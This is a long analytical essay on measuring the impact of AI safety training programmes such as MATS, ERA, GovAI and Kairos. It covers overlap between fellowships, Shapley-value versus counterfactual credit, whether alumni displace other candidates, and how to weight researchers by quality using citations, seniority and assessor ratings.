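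Clay posted his analysis on 2 January 2026, although Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work* dates it to January 2024. His question about counterfactual impact had therefore been open for months rather than years when she wrote it.

Clay also counted how many people had gone directly from one programme to another, in either direction. These were the strongest links:

| Programmes | People |
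|---|---|
| MATS and SPAR | 13 |
| GovAI and ERA | 13 |
| MATS and AI Safety Camp | 9 |
| GovAI and IAPS | 9 |
| MATS and ARENA | 7 |
| GovAI and Talos | 7 |
| MATS and ERA | 6 |

SPAR runs part-time research projects with mentors, and ERA is a research fellowship in Cambridge. GovAI, IAPS and Talos train people for AI governance and policy.

Some fellowships tend to come earlier in a career than others. About 20% of ERA's fellows went on to another fellowship, and 10% had come from one. At MATS, 7% went on to another and 15% had come from one. A funder who credited each researcher to the last programme before their first job would therefore favour MATS over ERA.

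The true overlap is probably larger than 21.5%. Clay estimates that his data cover a third to a half of the nine programmes' alumni, and he thinks people are more likely to leave the less competitive programmes off LinkedIn. He also counted only other fellowships, which leaves out most of the student groups, courses and conversations that people mention when they explain their careers.

Clay found that about 80% of alumni still work in AI safety, which gives a rough idea of how much double counting the fellowships alone could cause. If 80% is right, and holds equally for people who did more than one fellowship, about 518 of the 647 are in the field. If each fellowship counted all its own alumni, those 518 people would be counted at least 629 times, about a fifth too many. The 80% is uncertain because Clay produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of who counted. In *Talent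 Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek urges caution about it and suspects the true share is lower, especially for short or remote programmes.

Clay thought it inefficient that more than 10% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards. One commenter compared these fellows to undergraduates who do several internships before graduating. A second fellowship may add very little if it teaches the same things as the first, but if it teaches different things, the two together may achieve more than the sum of what each would have achieved alone.

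### When the claims add up to three, or to zero

Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research described three influences on his career in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. He said being around the student group at Harvard was "probably necessary" for him to consider AI safety seriously. A conversation with Buck Shlegeris on a retreat was "probably counterfactual" for getting his current job, and an internship at Redwood was necessary for taking it.

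Suppose Kaufman is right that he would not be a safety researcher without the group, the mentor and the fellowship. Removing any one of them would leave the field with one fewer researcher, so we can correctly credit each with a whole researcher. But those credits add up to three researchers, and the field gained only one.

The opposite problem arises when either of two programmes would have been enough. If we remove one, the person enters the field through the other, so each programme has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though removing both would lose the field a researcher. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. Each has a counterfactual effect of zero because the other would have invented it anyway.

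A funder who saw a counterfactual effect of zero for each programme might close both. Closing one would be sensible, but the other's effect would then no longer be zero.

One influence can also lead to another. Catherine Brewer applied to ERA because someone in Oxford's effective altruism group told her to, and then did the GovAI fellowship, which she found even more helpful. If she would not have heard of ERA otherwise, part of the group's effect came through ERA. To account for this, we can ask what would happen if a programme did not exist, including which other programmes the person would then attend.

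### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides a total among the contributors that produced it. To calculate it, we imagine the contributors joining one at a time, record how much each adds when it joins, and average each contributor's additions over every possible order.

Let v(S) be the chance that someone enters the field if only the programmes in the set S exist. With n programmes in total, the credit for programme i is:

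φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of programmes that leaves out programme i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of programmes in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the programmes in S come before programme i. The second bracket is what programme i adds to S.

Take a student who might be influenced by a student group and a fellowship. The chance that the student enters the field is:

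- With neither: 0
- With the group alone: 0.3
- With the fellowship alone: 0.2
- With both: 0.8

With two programmes there are only two orders:

| Order | Group adds | Fellowship adds |
|---|---|---|
| Group first | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fellowship first | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two Shapley values sum to 0.8, the student's chance of entering the field with both programmes. The counterfactual effects are 0.6 for the group (0.8 − 0.2) and 0.5 for the fellowship (0.8 − 0.3), which sum to 1.1. If 100 such students had access to both programmes, we would expect 80 to enter the field, but the group could claim 60 and the fellowship 50, for a total of 110.

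The excess of 0.3 is the part of the result that needs both programmes. Separately they would achieve 0.3 and 0.2, or 0.5 in all, but together they achieve 0.8. The counterfactual method credits each programme with all of the extra 0.3, while the Shapley value credits each with half of it.

The same rule gives a third of a researcher to each of three influences that were all necessary, and half a researcher to each of two programmes when either would have been enough on its own.

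Sempere presents the Shapley value as the only rule with four properties: the credits sum to the total, equivalent contributors get equal credit, a contributor who never makes any difference gets none, and credits for separate outcomes can be added together. The last property lets an analyst work out a fellowship's share of the credit for each researcher and add up the shares for a whole cohort.

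### Which rule to use for which decision

An analyst who doesn't know what each programme would achieve alone can split the total equally, or use survey answers such as the impact points from the 2020 survey as a rough credit share. Suppose our student rates the group as having "helped a lot" (10 points) and the fellowship as having "helped" (3 points). The possible credits are then:

| Rule | Group | Fellowship | Sum | Question |
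|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | What would we lose if only this programme closed? |
| Equal shares | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | How can we split the total if we know nothing else? |
| Survey-based shares | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.80 | How much does the student think each one helped? |
| Shapley shares | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 | What does each add on average over all orders? |

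A funder deciding whether to start the fellowship while the group already exists should use 0.5, because the chance would rise from 0.3 to 0.8. If the fellowship costs $30,000 a student, that is $60,000 for each additional researcher. Using the Shapley share instead would give a cost of about $86,000. A funder who could add researchers in other ways for $70,000 each would then turn down the fellowship, although it is cheaper.

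A funder who pays for both programmes should count the 0.8 additional researchers once. If the group costs $10,000 a student, the two programmes together cost $40,000 a student, or $50,000 per additional researcher. Adding the two counterfactual claims would give about $36,000 per researcher, which is too low.

The funder can also avoid double counting by valuing its grants in the order it makes them. If it funds the group first, the group adds 0.3 and the fellowship then adds 0.5, for a total of 0.8. These are the right values for the two funding decisions, but they are a poor measure of the organisers' past work because the second grant gets credit for all of the joint gain. If the fellowship had come first, it would have been credited with 0.2 instead of 0.5 for the same work. Someone comparing past performance may therefore prefer Shapley shares, which don't depend on the order of the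 grants.

Equal and survey-based shares are easy to misuse because the analyst has to supply the total being divided. Suppose the student had a 0.3 chance of entering the field with neither programme and a 0.8 chance with both. The two programmes together raised the chance by 0.5, so that is the total to divide. Surveys usually reach people who are already in the field, so an analyst can easily divide up a whole career and forget the part that would have happened anyway.

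### The argument over Shapley values

One of Sempere's arguments for Shapley values is that people who each maximise their own counterfactual effect can make worse choices as a group. In an example he takes from Rohin Shah, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to donate. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units of benefit, or each fund a separate project worth 10. The joint project fails without both donations, so if both choose it, each has a counterfactual effect of 15. Both may prefer that to the 10 from a separate project, and the world then gets 15 units instead of 20. The Shapley value of each donation to the joint project is 7.5, so donors who used Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

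Choosing by Shapley value can lead a funder to do less good, although *Cooperative or competitive altruism* calls it the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. In a variation on Sempere's example, Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project and cannot get his money back. Alice can produce 15 units by completing the project or 10 by funding something else. Her Shapley share of the joint project is still 7.5, so if she chose by Shapley value, she would fund the other option and produce 5 fewer units.

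Sempere also offers an informal proof that if everyone maximises their Shapley value per dollar, they maximise the total. The proof assumes that all the donors can still move their money, but Bob can't. If donors are all still free to choose, they can talk first and compare 15 with 20 directly, without any rule for dividing credit.

Funders of training programmes could easily make Alice's mistake. Suppose a funder can support either a fellowship that would produce three additional researchers or a student group that would produce one. Another funder is almost certain to support the fellowship, but the student group has no other backer. If either funder could pay for the whole fellowship, each has a Shapley share of 1.5 researchers, which looks better than the 1 from the student group. But offering the fellowship more money would add almost nothing, while a grant to the student group would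 add one researcher.

A reasonable compromise is to treat other people's firm commitments as fixed and divide credit only among those who are still deciding. If funders agree on a joint plan, we can treat them as a single contributor. Sempere points out that with one contributor, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual effect.

### Who counts as a contributor

Shapley shares also depend on how we count the contributors. Sempere imagines an organisation in India that sends people reminders to get vaccinated. Its reminders lead to 500,000 more vaccinations, which also require the government's clinics, so the organisation gets credit for 250,000. If we count the government as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the organisation's credit falls to about 45,000, although it has done the same work.

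Sempere notes that the organisation still looks more cost-effective than the agencies, at $2.20 per vaccination compared with about $17. The ranking holds because everyone in the comparison shares the same list of partners. It could change when a funder compares programmes with different numbers of partners, which Sempere accepts is a problem.

The student group and fellowship show the same effect. In the second row of this table, the group is split into a reading group and a retreat that achieve nothing without each other. In the third, the student counts as a contributor too:

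| Contributors on the list | Fellowship's Shapley share | Fellowship's counterfactual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Group, fellowship | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Reading group, retreat, fellowship | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Student, group, fellowship | 0.20 | 0.5 |

Splitting the group raises its combined share from 0.45 to 0.50, so a student group could gain credit by registering its retreat as a separate organisation. Adding the student cuts the fellowship's share by almost half. A good argument supports including the student, who does the work, and respondents to the 2020 survey also credited their families and their own temperaments. An analyst comparing programmes should at least choose one list of influences in advance and use it for every programme.

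Shapley values also require much more data than counterfactual effects. The analyst has to estimate a person's chance of entering the field under every combination of influences, and there are four combinations for two influences, 16 for four and 1,024 for ten. Sempere offers an online calculator and suggests approximations for long lists, but these only help with the arithmetic, and the analyst still needs the estimates.

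A near-miss comparison could estimate the 0.5 that the fellowship adds for students who already have a group. Estimating the 0.2 it adds for students without one would require a second comparison, and most fellowships are already too small for the first. Nobody appears to have measured all four chances for any real pair of AI safety programmes. For now, Shapley shares in this field would rest on guesses about what people would have done with only one programme or neither.

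### Programmes and their funders

A programme and its funder can double count in the same way. Marius Hobbhahn credits MATS with Apollo Research's existence, but he also mentions the personal grants that let him start safety research and the philanthropists who provided Apollo's starting capital. If all of them were necessary, separate counterfactual estimates could credit each with the whole organisation.

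The invented fellowship from the basic calculation produced five additional researchers for $1.5 million. If two funders each pay half and the fellowship needs both, each funder can claim five researchers for $750,000, or $150,000 per researcher. The real cost is $300,000 per researcher, which is the full cost divided by the full number of additional researchers, whoever paid.

A funder weighing a grant also has to consider how other funders will respond. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity's commitment of $1 million to buy bed nets attracts another $400,000 from the Gates Foundation, which would otherwise have spent it on something half as valuable. The charity's counterfactual effect is worth $1.2 million, which is the $1.4 million spent on nets minus the $200,000 worth of good the foundation's money would have done elsewhere.

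In another example, the charity's $1 million displaces $500,000 that a government department would have spent on nets. The department instead spends that money on something half as valuable, so the charity's effect is worth $750,000. If a fellowship grant displaces another funder's money in this way, the grant's value depends on how many researchers that funder adds with the money it saves.

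## Whether someone else would have done the job

A programme can displace people as well as other funders' money. Suppose a research organisation can afford ten researchers and has 60 applicants who could do the work. A fellowship trains five people who would otherwise have gone into finance, and the organisation hires all five. Each counts as an additional researcher under the definition used so far, but the organisation still employs ten people. If the five it would have hired instead were about as good and have left the field, the fellowship has added nothing.

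A programme adds a full researcher only if the person would not otherwise have entered AI safety and the job would not otherwise have gone to someone about as good. Laura Thomas-Walters raised the second condition in her audit. Kairos has good evidence only for the first. It traced about 80 people who took full-time AI safety jobs after its programmes, and it credits itself with a large share of those careers, partly because many of the 80 had been through no other programme. It doesn't report who else the employers could have hired.

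Comparing a fellowship's alumni with the applicants it narrowly rejected doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. If those applicants are also the runners-up for the jobs alumni get, each alumnus hired lowers the comparison group's placement rate. The study would then find a large effect even though the number of people working in the field had not changed.

Replacement is how much of an alumnus's work someone about as good would have done if the alumnus had not taken the job. We can express it as a factor from 0 (none of the work) to 1 (all of it). The factor is high when jobs are scarce and low when suitable candidates are scarce.

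### Which jobs have a queue

Weronika Żurek estimates in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted about 1,100 full-time staff in the whole field in September 2025. About 600 of them did technical work, and their number was growing by 21% a year. At that rate the field gains roughly 130 technical staff a year, or one for every 15 to 20 fellows.

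The real queue is shorter because, as commenters pointed out, the count covers organisations known for AI safety and misses many researchers elsewhere, especially in universities. Neav Topaz and colleagues put the number of researchers at a few thousand in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists* (2026). If there are 3,000 and their number also grows by 21% a year, the field adds 630 researchers a year, or one for every three or four fellows. The queue is shorter still because some fellows are not yet looking for a job, others do more than one programme, and people who leave the field create vacancies. Even so, employers do not seem to be short of junior applicants.

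MATS's growth figures are harder to interpret. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 essay by someone who helped build MATS, reports that fellowship applications are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers is growing only 1.25-fold. After three years at those rates, there would be nearly six times as many applicants and about twice as many researchers. In the discussion of the essay, its author says MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.

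The essay concludes that the field needs more training programmes and founders. If training places are the limit, another fellowship would put more researchers to work. But if employers lack posts or supervisors, it would only add to the number of people waiting for jobs. The two growth rates fit either explanation. Weak applications may also account for part of the gap. Applications to SPAR, which Kairos runs, rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and Kairos says many more of them now seem to be of lower quality.

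Evidence from employers suggests that a shortage of supervision is a large part of the problem. Żurek cites John Teichman of MATS, who interviewed hiring managers and concluded that organisations have too few experienced researchers to mentor newcomers, and so hire people who need little supervision. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found that only 11 of 69 open roles stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median among those 11 was four years. In November 2026 Anthropic (2026) was recruiting professors, technical founders and senior engineers for temporary research posts at the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. It said that framing a research agenda matters more as AI models improve.

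An experienced hire can add more than one person's work. Żurek suggests that a good head of operations might let an organisation hire several more researchers, and a research manager could do the same by supervising them. The replacement factor then falls below zero, because the hire creates openings for other people.

The shortage seems greatest outside research. Topaz and colleagues say research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often have five or fewer qualified people among hundreds of applicants. They base this on their own experience and anecdotes from organisations they know. They were launching a programme for generalists at the time. Żurek reports an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. She warns that her review relies heavily on a few prolific sources, including MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers.

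AI safety organisations can attract many applicants and still struggle to fill posts. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced people trying to enter the field and seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post, and one manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready for the next stage. Yet posts stayed open for months, and some employers preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk a bad hire.

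That preference is better evidence of whether someone else would have done the job than the 670 applications are. If an employer would have left the post empty, the person it hired did not take the job from anyone else, however many people applied. A funder needs to know how many of the applicants the employer would have been willing to hire.

### If new donations create more posts

Replacement will fall if funding for new posts grows faster than the supply of suitable people. Topaz and colleagues expected funding to grow over two to three years, and warned that the money would sit unused without people to deploy it. Anthropic has since gone public. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. One per cent of that would exceed the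 roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving is projected to spend on AI safety in 2026.

The money may arrive slowly or go to other causes. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and charities in global health and animal welfare are hoping for donations too. As Canelakes (2026) notes in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, the founders' pledge is voluntary and can be revoked. Its value also depends on the share price. Grantmakers would have to find projects to fund, and new researchers would still need supervisors. More money could therefore make grantmakers and managers scarcer well before it reduces competition for junior research posts.

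The replacement factor should reflect the job market in the years when an alumnus will work, so today's market is only a starting point. Suppose others would have done 80% of a junior researcher's work in the first two years, but only 30% in the next three because there are more posts. The researcher then adds 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.7 = 2.5 researcher-years over the five years. Using 80% throughout would give only 1.

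### How a programme can help when posts are scarce

Speeding up someone's career adds research if the job they take would otherwise have stayed empty. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Max Nadeau, who now works at Coefficient Giving, calls a 2022 workshop "a major acceleration to my career". At the workshop, a member of Redwood Research's community offered him a job teaching at Redwood's bootcamp, which led to an internship. Redwood might well have found another teacher, in which case Nadeau's career gained more time than the field did.

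A better match can add research without any new people or posts. Two researchers in the wrong jobs might each do 70% of what they could. If a fellowship helps them find out what they are good at and they swap jobs, the field gains 0.6 of a researcher-year every year. Programmes can also make matches worse. Topaz and colleagues think research fellowships draw in people who would be better at running projects, because there is no comparable route into that work.

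Fellowships help employers choose whom to hire, because a mentor who has worked with a fellow for three months knows much more about them than an interviewer does. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes a candidate who went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. If a fellowship saves a senior researcher 40 hours of interviews and work tests, that is 2% of a 2,000-hour working year. If it also lets the employer fill the post three months sooner, the gain is a quarter of a year, or about 12 times as much.

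Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database in which programmes share what they know about participants and applicants, with their consent, so that other employers can use it. Someone who comes second for one job could then hear about another, so the field would be less likely to lose a researcher when the first employer chooses someone else.

A new organisation can create jobs for a whole team. MATS says 10% of the alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded AI safety or security start-ups that are still active. The best-known example is Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn says would not exist without MATS. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he explains that the fellowship gave him time to develop a research agenda, run experiments and find his first colleagues.

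Apollo had 19 full-time-equivalent staff in the September 2025 count. MATS could claim some credit for up to 19 years of work each year if nobody else would have founded anything similar and Apollo's staff and money would otherwise have gone outside AI safety. The gain is smaller if philanthropists would have funded another safety organisation that also hired people, or if Apollo's staff left safety jobs that nobody else could fill. A new organisation therefore adds most when there is spare money and capable people are waiting for jobs, although training one more junior researcher adds least under those conditions.

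The field may already have enough founders. Żurek found no solid evidence of a shortage and thought the problem might instead be a lack of support for them. GovAI now offers prospective founders a year's salary and $150,000 in seed funding (*Entrepreneur-in-Residence*, 2026). One of the two alumni organisations it names, Trajectory Labs, builds safety evaluations and training environments for leading AI companies.

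A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* guessed that companies selling loosely safety-related training environments to these firms mostly make things worse. The essay's author replied that he knew of only two such start-ups from AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promote it. A funder who counts new organisations still has to check what each one does.

### Adding up years and months

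We can combine new and accelerated entrants in one formula:

researcher-years added = N × T × (1 − ρₙ) + A × (m / 12) × (1 − ρₐ)

N and T mean the same as in the basic calculation. A is the number of people who enter earlier than they otherwise would have, and m is the average number of months gained. The replacement factors are ρₙ for new entrants and ρₐ for those who enter earlier. The formula assumes that people who start earlier don't also leave earlier.

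Each replacement factor depends on three estimates:

ρ = f × g × (1 − e)

- f is the chance that the employer would otherwise have filled the post.
- g is the share of the alumnus's work that the next candidate would have done.
- e is the chance that this candidate, once passed over, does equally useful safety work that nobody else would have done.

Suppose a fellowship brings one new person into the field for five years and gets another to start nine months early. The new entrant takes a junior research post that had many good applicants. Otherwise, the employer would certainly have hired someone else, who would have done 90% as much. That applicant has a 20% chance of finding other useful safety work instead, so the replacement factor is 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

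The second person is an experienced researcher in a post that is hard to fill. There is only a 30% chance that the employer would have hired anyone else during those nine months. That candidate would have done 80% as much and has a 25% chance of doing other useful safety work, so the factor is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.18.

| Replacement | New entrant | Early entrant | Total researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
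| None | 5.00 | 0.75 | 5.75 |
| Half for both | 2.50 | 0.38 | 2.88 |
| 0.72 for new, 0.18 for early | 1.40 | 0.62 | 2.02 |
| Complete | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nine months make up 13% of the total before adjusting for replacement and 31% after applying the factors from the example. A funder who ignores replacement will therefore tend to favour programmes that recruit many beginners over those that bring experienced people in sooner.

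Accounting for replacement could greatly reduce the estimate for a real programme. The earlier estimates for BlueDot's 2022 course, which assume six months of acceleration, add up to about 162 researcher-years. Applying a replacement factor of 0.72 to everyone would reduce this to 45, and a factor of 0.18 would reduce it to 133.

### Asking employers who was next

Employers know more than alumni about who else could have done the job, but programmes have published almost nothing from employers. The closest example comes from 80,000 Hours, which noted that in 15 of its headhunting cases, the hiring organisation chose someone it had not otherwise been considering. This is useful evidence about the search, but the employer might have found someone equally good without this help.

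A funder could ask employers four questions soon after they hire an alumnus:

- If this person had turned you down, would you have hired another candidate, searched again or left the post empty?
- How much of this person's work could the next candidate have done?
- How many months would the post have stayed empty?
- Do you know what the next candidate is doing now?

The answers would give rough values for f, g and e, and show how much sooner the employer filled the post. Employers should answer before they have worked with the new person for long, because a successful hire can come to seem irreplaceable. Someone independent of the programme should ask, since many employers recruit from the same programmes and depend on the same funders. The survey should also include hires who never did a fellowship, to show whether alumni are unusually hard to replace.

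To learn what happens when an employer can't hire its first choice, a researcher could collect cases where that person turned the job down and record whether the employer hired the runner-up, how long that took and whether the post disappeared. With about 43 randomly chosen cases, the estimate of f would be accurate to within 15 percentage points at 95% confidence. Posts that first choices turn down may be less attractive, so the researcher should compare cases with similar pay, location and seniority.

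The same question applies to the runner-up's next job. If the runner-up takes a post at another safety organisation that a third person would have filled, the field has still gained nobody. Following the candidates through two or three jobs would show whether this chain of displacement usually ends with someone filling a post that would have stayed empty or with a capable person leaving the field.

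## Weighting researchers by quality

A plain count of researcher-years gives every researcher's year equal weight. Suppose one fellowship adds ten researchers and another adds four for the same money, with equally long careers. The second is the better grant if its researchers are on average more than two and a half times as productive as the first's. A plain count would still favour the first, because it doesn't measure productivity.

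Analysts have based quality weights on job titles, seniority, assessors' opinions and results such as publications.

### How unevenly scientists produce

The most detailed evidence on differences between researchers comes from citations. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years and modelled the number as a product:

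citations to a paper = ability × luck

Ability is a fixed number for each scientist, and luck is a new random draw for each paper. On a logarithmic scale, luck had a variance of 0.93 and ability 0.21, so luck accounts for about 82% of the variation between individual papers. Over a career, luck mostly averages out, while differences in ability and in the number of papers remain.

Daniel and Todd used this model to estimate career citation totals in *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021). By their estimate, the top 1% of these physicists receive about 7% of all citations, the top 10% receive 34%, and the top 20% receive 51%. The commenter's guess that the best three people at an AI safety camp achieve more than the other 12 implies a similar spread, since those three are the top 20% of the camp.

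The physicists had all stayed in research for 20 years, and the spread would be wider if the data included people who published a paper or two and left. Lotka's law, a rule of thumb from 1926, implies that 60% of authors in a field publish only once, although *How does prolific professors influence on the citation impact of their university* notes that most studies have found smaller differences than Lotka predicted.

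It is also unclear how much of the lasting difference is due to talent. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that a model in which scientists copy citations at random from other papers' reference lists could explain the same data.

### How one person can decide a cohort's value

Sinatra and colleagues' model uses lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm, σ (sigma), measures the spread:

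mean / median = e^(σ²/2)

For the physicists' career citations, σ is about 0.87. Nobody appears to have measured σ for AI safety research. If it were 1.5, mean output per researcher would be about three times the median.

If the median researcher produces 1 unit and σ is 1.5, ten researchers spaced evenly through the distribution, at the 5th percentile, the 15th and so on up to the 95th, produce 24 units. The best produces 11.8, the second best 4.7 and the other eight together 7.8. Replacing the best with someone at the 99th percentile would raise the total to 45. About one in ten cohorts of this size would include someone from the top 1% by luck, so a funder who saw a programme's output rise from 24 to 45 would have little reason to think the programme had improved.

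| | σ = 0.87 (physicists' citations) | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean as a multiple of the median | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Share produced by the top 1% | 7% | 20% |
| Share produced by the best of the ten | 30% | 48% |
| Share produced by the best two of the ten | 48% | 68% |
| Standard error of a ten-person average | 34% | 92% |
| Researchers needed for a standard error of 20% | 28 | 212 |

The invented fellowship from the basic calculation adds five researchers per cohort. With the wider spread, a funder would need more than 40 cohorts to estimate their average quality with a standard error of 20%. A programme's past average is therefore a poor guide to its next cohort, even if the funder can measure each researcher's output perfectly.

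### Why citations are a poor measure of safety value

MATS reports its fellows' citations as evidence of impact. According to *Applying to MATS*, fellows have co-authored more than 160 papers with over 7,800 citations, or about 49 per paper. These citations show that other researchers pay attention to the work, but they don't reliably measure its value for safety. A method that makes AI systems easier to control may also make them more useful, in which case companies will cite it while they build more powerful products. Safety researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots, has done more good or harm. Other useful work attracts no citations, such as a confidential test that leads a company to delay a model.

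Citations also take years to accumulate. Wang, Song and Barabási, in *Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact*, describe short-term citations as an unreliable guide to long-term impact. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, fellows from cohort 5.0 average 42 citations and those from cohort 9.0 average 2. The newer cohort had had about six months to publish, so the gap does not mean the older fellows are 20 times as good.

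Few fellows have published enough for anyone to separate their ability from luck. Sinatra and colleagues needed about 20 papers to estimate a physicist's ability to within 10%, but the median fellow in every MATS cohort has three papers or fewer. If the physicists' variances applied to fellows with two papers each, luck would account for about 69% of the differences in their average citations on a logarithmic scale.

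### Seniority and job titles

Seniority is easier to observe. A career calculator that a first-year university student published in 2026 counts each of a researcher's first two years as 0.30 of a standard year, each of the next two as 0.70, and each later year as 0.80. With these weights, a six-year career is worth 3.6 standard years and a two-year career is worth 0.6.

The 0.30 comes from a 1989 study of Norwegian universities, in which the more productive half of the academics produced almost 85% of the output. The other half produced about 15%, or 0.30 of the average per person. The student assumed that junior researchers belong in the lower half, put the boundary between the halves at 0.65–0.70, and used that for years three and four. He gave no separate derivation for the 0.80.

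The study covered tenured academics, so its lower half is less productive senior staff, and it has no data on people in their first two years. Sinatra and colleagues followed the same people over time, so their data are more relevant. The most successful physicists almost tripled their yearly output during their careers, which is close to the rise from 0.30 to 0.80, but other physicists' output grew much less.

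Newcomers' papers are not necessarily worse. Sinatra and colleagues found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found the same in a broader population of scientists, though not among academics around the time they received tenure. A discount for junior researchers should therefore mainly reflect how little they publish, and an analyst who already counts papers should not also apply the discount. Two years may also be too long to weight newcomers to AI safety at 0.30 if Kairos is right that promising ones now take five to nine months to have an impact.

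Seniority weights raise the value of acceleration relative to a plain count of new entrants. If a fellowship gets someone started a year earlier and their useful career ends on the same date, a six-year career becomes a seven-year one. The weighted total rises from 3.6 to 4.4, so the extra year is worth 0.80. Counting it at 0.30, the weight for a beginner's year, would be too low because the person also gains seniority a year earlier.

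Weights based on job titles, like the Center for AI Safety's scientist-equivalence, can give people of the same ability very different values. Suppose two equally able fellows apply for the same scientist's post, and one gets it while the other becomes an engineer. Under the Center's weights, the first would count ten times as much as the second, although the only difference between them is one employer's decision.

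Employers' decisions can be badly wrong. Beth Barnes once hoped an AI lab would extend her fixed-term role, but it offered her a very junior job as an operations assistant instead. By 2023 she was running the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation.

Job titles contain some information about a researcher's value, since a professor can direct a whole group. But much of that value comes from the post rather than the person who holds it. If a professorship has a weight of 10, and the next candidate would have done 90% as well in it but no useful safety work without it, the person who got the post added only 1 of the 10.

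### Whether assessors can recognise quality in advance

Barnes tells her story in LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), which also includes an informal test by an anonymous senior researcher. The researcher listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who were already motivated by AI safety, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and rated them again based on what they had done since. On a ten-point scale, the average change was 0.05 and the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37.

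The average change shows only that the first ratings were neither too generous nor too harsh overall. The standard deviation of the changes matters more, and 1.37 is large given that most scores fell between 5 and 8. If the scores were spread evenly over those four numbers both times, that standard deviation would imply a correlation of only about 0.25 between the first and second ratings. A wider spread would imply a higher correlation. The two people who now seemed best had first struck the researcher as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

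The test could overstate or understate how well first impressions predict careers. The researcher reconstructed the early ratings from memory, knowing how the careers had turned out, which probably made the ratings look more accurate. But some of the 60 will have improved in ways nobody could have foreseen at a first meeting.

Fellowships have more information about applicants than someone who has met them once. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, part of an unsigned analysis from May 2026, compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts, with 55 to 67 fellows compared in each.

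Even these figures are too high, because the analysis fitted and tested each model on the same people. The first model used about five measures from the application and the other two about nine. In samples this small, measures unrelated to the ratings would by chance explain roughly 9% of the variation in the first cohort and 14–17% in the others. MATS concluded that applications can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but ranking the top fifth is largely guesswork.

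MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that in one cohort a timed coding test predicted who got in fairly well but had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings, and that MATS found the same pattern in later data. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. That may be right, but only successful applicants have ratings. Someone who got in with a low coding score presumably had other strengths, which could hide a real benefit of coding skill. The same problem probably makes applications as a whole look less informative than they are.

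Mentors' ratings are an imperfect standard too. Mentors score fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but a single general impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation in the scores. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlation between mentors' ratings and reviewers' grades for fellows' research plans was 0.23 in one cohort, 0.11 in the next and 0.06 in the third. Plan grades had almost no correlation with later publications. A funder's choice between these measures would therefore largely decide which fellows counted as the best.

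Experienced researchers also disagree about which research is worth doing. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by an AI model. When two proposals answered the same question, a researcher's initial preference matched their colleagues' 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers held with strong confidence after discussing the proposals with a partner, but these made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. The proposals had already passed several rounds of filtering, so the researchers would probably agree more about unfiltered proposals.

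Differences between researchers are clearly somewhat predictable. Daniel and Todd cite a study of International Mathematical Olympiad contestants in which each extra point was associated with 4.5% more citations in mathematics. Compounded, a ten-point lead on the contest's 42-point scale predicts about 55% more citations. This difference is useful but small compared with the gaps between researchers.

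### Weights that reward agreement or past funding

When a weight comes from people in the field, it may partly measure how much a researcher agrees with them. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that applicants for summer 2026 ranked AI risks and received 0 to 100 points for how closely their order matched a reference order. An applicant with a high score may have good judgement, or may have read the same essays as the person who wrote the reference order. If the reference order is wrong, applicants who rank the risks correctly lose points.

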